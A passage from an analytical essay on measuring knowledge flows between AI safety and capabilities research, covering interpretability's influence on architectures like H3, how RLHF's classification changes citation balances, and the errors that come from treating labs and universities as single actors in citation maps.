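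The tests stayed in use longer than both designs. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a better-known state space model, used the induction task and called it "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) still included an induction test. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) begins its experiments with a harder form of associative recall, which it credits to a 2024 paper by Arora and colleagues. In one setting of that test, a Transformer scored 99% and Mamba's successor scored 49%. A citation count would record the reference to Arora's paper as one capabilities paper citing another, although safety research had helped to make such tests popular.

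### Did this advance capabilities?

H3 prompted safety researchers to argue about whether they should publish interpretability work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, treats H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of the example.

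Some commenters were more worried. They argued that capabilities are easier to improve than safety and that many more people work on them, so any general insight into how models work will mostly help capabilities. One claimed that researchers had tried to use interpretability for capabilities far more often than for safety.

Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, but one workable safety idea could matter a great deal because good ones are scarce. Others pointed to safety techniques that came from interpretability, such as steering a model by changing its internal activity.

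The sceptics also argued that earlier claims of this kind had not led to lasting improvements in the best models. They thought restricting publication would do more damage by holding back a young field. One of them conceded that the lack of successes was weak evidence, since a single important advance could outweigh many failures. After Mamba matched Transformers at modest sizes, some who had played down the risk became less confident, though they still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

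The prediction about the state of the art now looks too cautious. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the leading open model and says it combines a form of linear attention with other attention layers. H3's best version was also a hybrid. But linear attention is older than Anthropic's paper, so the resemblance doesn't show that research on induction heads influenced Kimi K3.

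The papers are good evidence that knowledge from a lab's safety team reached outside capabilities researchers and affected what they built, but weak evidence that it sped up progress. Fu and colleagues already had state space models, linear attention and an older recall task, and anyone comparing these models with Transformers might have found the same weakness. Anthropic's paper gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think the weakness was important, which probably saved some time, but nobody knows how much.

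### How widely interpretability research spreads

One case can't show how often this happens. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) combined three kinds of evidence to measure the influence of interpretability and analysis research on the rest of language processing. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They also used titles and abstracts to sort 556 influential or influenced papers by theme, along with 29 more that survey respondents named.

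Interpretability papers were well cited. To stop a few famous papers from dominating the comparison, Mosbach and colleagues calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper from another subfield in the same year. The chance was 57% against machine translation in 2023. Only papers on ethics and large language models did better that year.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but other subfields also got many of their citations from outside, and interpretability did not stand out among them. The subfield of most papers was also predicted by a trained classifier, whose accuracy at recognising interpretability was 78% on one test set and 88% on another. If it missed an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to others in the subfield would be counted as coming from outside. Mosbach and colleagues did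 check their findings on papers whose subfields they knew.

Interpretability papers had the second-highest median betweenness of any subfield, after papers on large language models. This shows that they are well placed to connect other papers in the citation network, but it doesn't show that ideas spread through them.

The influential interpretability papers were cited mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects were cited mostly for their methods, which is unsurprising because many of them introduced popular models and datasets.

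Mosbach and colleagues then looked at 456 papers outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods. This counts against the common complaint that interpretability never helps anyone build anything, but it doesn't show how often interpretability helps, because the sample contains only papers already marked as highly influenced.

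The influence was sometimes a dataset rather than an insight into how models work. Some of the new methods reduce bias in language models and cite interpretability papers for their datasets of stereotypes. The coding scheme would count those citations under "dataset or tool" rather than "idea built on".

Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 were highly influenced by some interpretability work and 28 by none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability work probably doesn't drive the most influential papers. But they give no matching figure for the influence of machine translation or any other subfield, so it's unclear whether 22 out of 50 is high or low.

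The survey results are consistent with this. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Of those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Almost a third of all respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, the work closest to what the labs' capabilities teams do. Respondents who knew the subfield best rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

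The study covers a much broader subject than safety, and its initial set leaves out the machine-learning conferences and Anthropic's website, where much of the work on models' internal mechanisms appears. Forty-one percent of the respondents were doctoral students, so the survey mostly reflects academic research. The study's method would still suit research into how capabilities work uses safety work. An analyst could count the citations, code their purposes and ask the citing authors what they would have done without the cited work, which reference lists can't show.

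### When safety work becomes ordinary practice

Sorting papers into safety and capabilities is harder when a method's role changes. RLHF began partly as safety work. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. By one rough count, the number of RLHF papers on arXiv rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

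Most of those 1,777 papers are probably not about preventing harm. They number more than twice the 744 safety papers that the three machine-learning conferences accepted in 2025, so a keyword search that counts every mention of human feedback as safety could fill the corpus with ordinary training research. But excluding them all would also remove research on how RLHF fails.

The choice can reverse the direction of flow. In the invented matrix, safety papers cite capabilities papers 8,800 times and receive 3,800 citations in return. Suppose the matrix classes all RLHF papers as capabilities. Safety papers cite them 1,500 times and other capabilities papers cite them 10,000 times, while the RLHF papers themselves cite safety papers 500 times and other capabilities papers 2,000 times. Moving them all to safety changes the totals:

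$$\text{made}=8{,}800-1{,}500+2{,}000=9{,}300$$

$$\text{received}=3{,}800-500+10{,}000=13{,}300$$

| | RLHF as capabilities | RLHF as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers citing capabilities papers | 8,800 | 9,300 |
| Capabilities papers citing safety papers | 3,800 | 13,300 |
| Safety's balance | −0.40 | +0.18 |

Classing RLHF as safety rather than capabilities changes safety research from a net user of capabilities research into a net contributor to it, even though the papers and citations stay the same. Anyone who wants a particular result can therefore get it by choosing how to class RLHF.

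It would be fairer to class RLHF papers by their stated aim than by their date, using a coder who doesn't know when each paper came out. A compromise that counts the early papers as safety and the later ones as capabilities would roughly match how people used the method. But it would make safety look like a source of RLHF research even if the early papers had been written only to improve performance. Papers can only cite older work, so nearly all citations between the two groups would run from capabilities to safety.

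The label also affects what safety researchers seem to take from the labs. In the example, safety papers from outside the labs make 4,000 references to lab papers, of which 2,500 (63%) are to capabilities papers. If 800 of those 2,500 are to the labs' RLHF papers, and the analyst relabels only those papers as safety, the capabilities share falls to 43%. The labs' share of all references stays at 40%, because relabeling doesn't change who wrote the papers. Claims about dependence on the labs are therefore less sensitive to labeling than claims about dependence on capabilities research.

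The most transparent solution is to give RLHF its own row and column in the matrix. Readers can then add it to either side and see how much the result depends on that choice. Interpretability may also need its own row and column if architecture researchers use it more.

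## Where treating an institution as one actor fails

Institution-level maps combine the papers of everyone who lists the same affiliation. They rest on three assumptions: that each author belongs to one institution, that people who name the same institution share knowledge and aims, and that an affiliation shows where people did the work and who shaped it. Each assumption is partly false, and the errors differ between labs and universities.

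### Authors with more than one institution

Authors change jobs, hold two posts at once, or spend a few months somewhere as an intern or fellow.

Job changes are common, and many are moves from universities to companies. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched publication records to U.S. employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. The share of new AI doctorates going into industry rose even faster, from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Zhao and colleagues.

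Researchers' moves between institutions cause errors when a database or an analyst applies a person's latest employer to older papers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. At least six of the people credited on it, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, are listed as Anthropic staff in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023). Using their later employer would credit Anthropic with part of a paper that came out before the company existed.

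This kind of error probably favours the labs. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. If their university papers are credited to their new employers, the labs get credit for some of the universities' most-cited work.

With correctly dated affiliations, a flow matrix can still record a self-citation as knowledge moving between labs. When an Anthropic paper cites the GPT-3 paper, the matrix records a flow from OpenAI to Anthropic, even if one of the six is an author on both.

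Other moves never appear in publication data. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others who moved between universities. Three years later, those who left were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from that comparison, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Someone who joins a lab and stops publishing looks the same in the data as someone who gave up research, so a map based on papers will miss part of what the labs gain by hiring.

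The employment data end in 2021 and cover companies of every kind. Safety researchers at frontier labs may publish more than the average researcher who moves to a company, since the labs still release much of their safety work. But unusually many of the people who publish conference papers may later leave for companies. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia.

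Joint appointments are common too, though most don't involve companies. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2019) examined 22 million journal articles and found that almost one in three from 2019 had an author with multiple affiliations. About 60% of these multiple affiliations were between academic institutions. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, the share of academics with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Both figures are probably too low, because the records leave out most consulting.

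A few double affiliations can change how institutions rank. Hottenrott and colleagues imagine a university with four researchers, a college with three and an institute with two, where each researcher publishes one article. If two of the university's researchers also list the institute, full counting raises the institute from two articles to four. The institute then passes the college and ties with the university, although nobody has done more research.

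The opposite error happens when a database omits an author's second affiliation. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) compared four databases and found cases where one recorded an author's first institution but not the second. If an author has posts at Berkeley and a lab, such a database could credit the paper only to whichever is listed first.

Some affiliations are only honorary, and people sometimes work with an institution without becoming affiliated with it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper on AI policy and safety research, lists Jeff Clune in its acknowledgements as a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield as a policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. It also notes there that Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind only after the manuscript was written.

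Many papers have footnotes such as "work done prior to joining" a company or "work done during an internship". These can change which institution should get the credit. In one online discussion of safety papers, a reader cited a front-page footnote showing that an author had been an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI while working on a paper, and argued that this made it entirely the center's paper.

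An analyst studying where research happens should use the footnote, but one studying who has contact with the labs should also consider the new employer. Dragan links the paper's authors to Google DeepMind, but that isn't evidence that DeepMind had any part in the paper.

### Do fellowships make universities look central?

Fellowship programmes such as MATS combine several of these problems. Fellows may still belong to a university, their mentors may work at a lab, and the programme may be named only in the acknowledgements. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, two authors thank MATS for making their work on the project possible.

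A reader suggested that universities might look so central on the Columbia students' map because such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students accepted that their data could credit universities with work done close to industry. They planned to check how often this happened, and how many of their authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other ties to fellowships.

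Suppose, for example, that a programme runs ten projects, each with a mentor from the same lab and two fellows from different universities. If the fellows list their universities, each paper links the lab to two universities and the universities to each other. The ten papers create 30 links, all involving a university and none involving the programme. If the fellows list the programme instead, the same papers create ten links between the programme and the lab, and none involving the universities.

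The reader's explanation may therefore be right about fellowship papers in general, but it is less convincing for the students' map. Only papers in the corpus can affect the map, and the reader suspected that many fellowship papers weren't among its 200. Adding them, as the reader recommended, could make universities look even more central unless the students also changed how they credited the fellows.

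Papers written through mentoring programmes such as MATS make the labs look more open. A lab employee who mentors two doctoral students through MATS creates links to two universities that may have had no say in the project. The lab is still in contact with outside researchers, but this is different from two institutions agreeing to work together. The best solution is to record both the student's university and the programme, then draw the map once with each.

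### What people at the same institution share

A company has much more control over its researchers than a university does. Its managers can choose projects, move staff between teams and block papers. Strauss and colleagues write that companies increasingly keep their findings internal and that their research teams have become tightly integrated with product teams. A professor can usually choose a topic and publish without asking the university's leaders.

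Because of this control, a company's papers are a selected part of its research. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers that came with code. Only 4.7% of the papers written entirely by company researchers had gone from preprint to full publication, compared with 23.2% of purely academic papers. Both figures are low, which suggests that the data missed some conference versions, but that alone would not explain such a large gap.

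The papers that companies publish may also be unusually academic. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that the remaining industry papers may be "essentially academic research" by people with academic backgrounds. If so, a map could show that a lab's published work resembles university work but reveal little about the rest of the company.

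Even in a centrally controlled lab, people can have different aims. A safety team may want to delay a model that a product team wants to release. Around the time Anthropic was founded, several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left to join it, including Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Chris Olah, who had led its interpretability team. Whatever their reasons for leaving, "OpenAI" covered a different group of safety researchers after they left.

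Mergers also change what a name covers. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues' data start in January 2020, more than three years before the merger. For the period before the merger, a total for "Google DeepMind" could include DeepMind alone or both groups, and the choice affects any trend that crosses April 2023.

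A merger can also raise the self-citation rate even if every researcher cites the same work as before. Suppose two labs each make 1,000 references a year, 200 to their own papers and 100 to the other lab's. Each has a self-citation rate of 20%. After they merge, 600 of the combined lab's 2,000 references are to its own papers, so the rate rises to 30%. An analyst can avoid this false jump by treating the two labs as one throughout the data, or by counting their former staff separately for a few years after the merger.

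Universities have the opposite problem, because a shared name may mean very little. A computer scientist who tests language models and a philosopher who studies fairness can work at the same university for years without meeting. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in academia. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than others did, and collaborated less across disciplines. The survey didn't compare colleagues at the same university, but a university that employs both groups probably has the same disagreements.

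Self-citation and insularity therefore mean different things in the two sectors. In this invented example, a university and a lab both make 18% of their references to their own papers:

| References to | University | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' own research group | 15% | 6% |
| Other people at the same institution | 3% | 12% |
| *All papers from the institution* | *18%* | *18%* |

Most of the university's figure comes from professors and their students building on their own earlier work. Hardly any knowledge moves between groups, so the university isn't acting as a unit. At the lab, teams mostly cite other teams. They may share models and tools and can discuss results long before publication, so treating the lab as one actor reflects a real exchange of knowledge.

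Calling an institution insular because it has few outside co-authors can also mean different things for a lab and a university. A lab may write most of its papers alone because of confidentiality rules, which its managers could change. When a university does so, the pattern usually reflects the habits of dozens of professors who each make their own decisions, and nobody is in a position to reverse it.

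### What an affiliation leaves out

An author's affiliation shows who employed or hosted them, or at least which institution they chose to list. It doesn't show who paid for the work, suggested the idea or supplied the model.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges public funding from Flanders, the European Union and the United States. It also acknowledges a fellowship from Apple for one author, GPT-4o credits from OpenAI that "enabled our experiments", and a person who helped in getting computing resources. Apple and OpenAI both supported the research, but neither form of support would appear as an affiliation.

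| Tie to a lab | Where to look for it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Affiliations and footnotes | Advisory posts and past jobs |
| Funding | Acknowledgements | Support the authors don't mention |
| Mentoring | Acknowledgements and fellowship websites | Informal advice |
| Access to models | Methods section and acknowledgements | Whether access was free, early or restricted |
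| Computing | Acknowledgements | Hardware used through a co-author |

Measuring industry ties by funding can give very different results from measuring them by affiliation. Gnewuch and colleagues, in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, note that the 10% share of papers with acknowledged industry funding is lower than the shares other researchers get from affiliations, and they describe their funding data as a lower bound. They also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. The two percentages cover different papers, but much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a tie, since a grant for one project is a narrower connection than any money an author has ever received from a company.

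Gnewuch and colleagues argue that funding shows industry influence more precisely than affiliation does. This is reasonable for university papers, where a grant can determine which project goes ahead. But a study of the labs also needs affiliations to identify the labs' own papers, which may not list a funder.

Mentoring is harder to see in authorship data, because a mentor may choose the question and correct the method without becoming an author. Houssard's results suggest that even a few company authors could matter more than their share of the author list implies. Teams that mixed academics with company researchers chose topics more like those of company teams than those of academic teams. They also reached full publication less often than academic teams, at 14.3%.

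Houssard takes this as a sign that company authors pull a project towards industry's interests and practices. But academics who already work on those topics may be more likely to find company co-authors. An analyst could separate the two explanations by checking whether academics' topics change after their first paper with a company.

Outsiders also influence the labs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, thanks the philosopher David Chalmers and seven others for comments on earlier drafts, and credits Derek Shiller with inspiring a control experiment added in a revision. An institution-level map would show none of these people's contributions to the paper.

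Access to models is the tie that matters most to the dispute over frontier AI. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have their models' usage records, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Companies typically restrict the access they give academics and require approval before publication. A university paper written under such an agreement would look independent on a map of affiliations, even though the company could have blocked its publication.

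Most access is much more ordinary. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* used Claude and GPT models to write and debug its code. This makes the labs software suppliers to the project and gives them no say over its findings. An analyst should record separately whether researchers used a lab's model as a tool, studied it, or needed the lab's permission, because only the last gives the lab direct control.

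To measure these ties, a coder can read each paper's acknowledgements and methods section and record every kind of tie it reports. Suppose 25 of 100 safety papers have a lab author. Among the other 75, five acknowledge lab funding, eight acknowledge a mentor from a lab and 30 tested a lab's model, with no overlap. Counting all these ties raises the number of papers connected to a lab from 25 to 68. But the 30 that only tested a model should be counted separately, because combining them with the others would treat buying access to a model as collaboration.

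### When one person is the only link

A researcher who changes jobs can create a link between two institutions that have never worked together. Suppose Ana writes a paper with two colleagues at a university in 2022, then joins a lab. In 2024 she writes a paper with three colleagues there, and it cites the 2022 paper. Nobody else from the university has written with anyone from the lab.

In the author network, the only path between a university colleague and a lab colleague runs through Ana. There are $2\times3=6$ such pairs, so her betweenness is 6, while everyone else's is 0.

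The institution network depends on how the analyst records her affiliation:

| Treatment of Ana | Pairs she connects | Joint lab–university papers | Citations from lab to university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation dated by paper | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Latest affiliation on both papers | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ana and her self-citation removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With dated affiliations, the analysis correctly shows no joint papers between the lab and the university. If the analyst uses Ana's latest affiliation for every paper, the 2022 paper has one lab author and two university authors, so it is wrongly counted as a collaboration. The lab's share of the cited paper also rises from zero to a third, so the citation from lab to university falls to 0.67.

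Removing Ana leaves two separate groups. Her link is real, since she took what she had learned at the university to the lab, and her new colleagues may have read the 2022 paper because of her. But it is evidence of one person's career, not of a relationship between the institutions.

### Testing an institution-level map

The most important check is to take every affiliation from the paper itself, as Yamauchi and Katsurai did, rather than from the author's current profile. Houssard classified authors by where they worked at the time of publication, using email addresses or affiliations extracted from preprints.

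The analyst also has to choose which version of a paper to use. In Houssard's data, full publication came about a year after the preprint on average, long enough for an author to change jobs and update the affiliation. The first public version usually better reflects where people did the work. If the two versions list different affiliations for an author, that person has probably moved, and the analyst can check for a footnote.

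The analyst should next remove the researchers who changed institutions and recalculate the results. Removing any well-connected people breaks paths between labs and universities, so the analyst should also, in a separate run, remove the same number of researchers who never moved but wrote about as many papers. If the number of paths falls by 40% without the movers and 35% without the others, moving made little difference. If the drop without the others is only 10%, movers account for much of the connection between labs and universities.

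Joint appointments need a different test because they may last for years. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) mapped the links created when one author listed two Austrian organisations at once. It then kept only the pairs that the same author listed again at least two years later, which cut the number of links by about a third, from 44,298 to 29,881. Links between universities mostly lasted, while those involving companies were often short-lived.

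How Schlager and colleagues treated these double affiliations changed their estimates of organisations' citation impact, but not the order of the top organisations. That is mildly reassuring for a ranking of the labs, though the study covered all fields of research in one country. Their two-year filter would be too strict for AI safety, because most safety papers are so recent that many genuine joint appointments have not had time to show up twice. The filter would also remove every internship, since they are meant to be short.

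Splitting a lab by team tests whether its researchers behave as one group. Some papers make this easy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* names Anthropic's interpretability team, and Ganguli and colleagues list who designed the research and who trained the models. But that list also shows how much the groups overlap. Sam McCandlish helped lead model training and worked on the evaluation system, and much of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the training infrastructure. Because of this overlap, assigning each person to one team would repeat the mistake of assigning each person to one institution.

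It is safer to assign people to teams using only the teams named in papers or on company websites, and to leave everyone else unassigned. Filling the gaps according to what people publish, so that anyone who mostly writes safety papers joins the safety team, makes the result partly circular, because people who write about safety will naturally cite other safety papers. Universities should be split as well, perhaps by the senior author's research group. Comparing a lab's safety team with the whole of Stanford would make the lab look more unified than it is.

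The analyst should then compare results for authors with results for institutions, because the choice of unit can change them a great deal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports homophily of 83.1% among authors but 71.2% among papers linked by a shared author. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a small number of authors who write with both safety and ethics researchers, since one such person can link many papers.

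If lab and university authors are close in the author network but their institutions share few papers, people like Ana are probably the reason. If two institutions share many papers, the analyst should check how many different people wrote them. A lab and a university with 20 joint papers look like close partners, but if the same professor is on 16 of them, the lab is mainly working with that professor.

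A last test compares the text of papers and ignores the links between them. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar academic and industry papers were in their wording and in the methods and datasets they mentioned. An analyst could make the same comparison between safety papers on the same topic and from the same year, excluding pairs with a shared author. If two Anthropic papers resemble each other more than an Anthropic paper resembles an OpenAI one, we learn something about the research from knowing which company published it. Treating Berkeley as a single actor would add little to knowing who works there if two Berkeley papers were no more alike than a Berkeley paper and a Stanford one.
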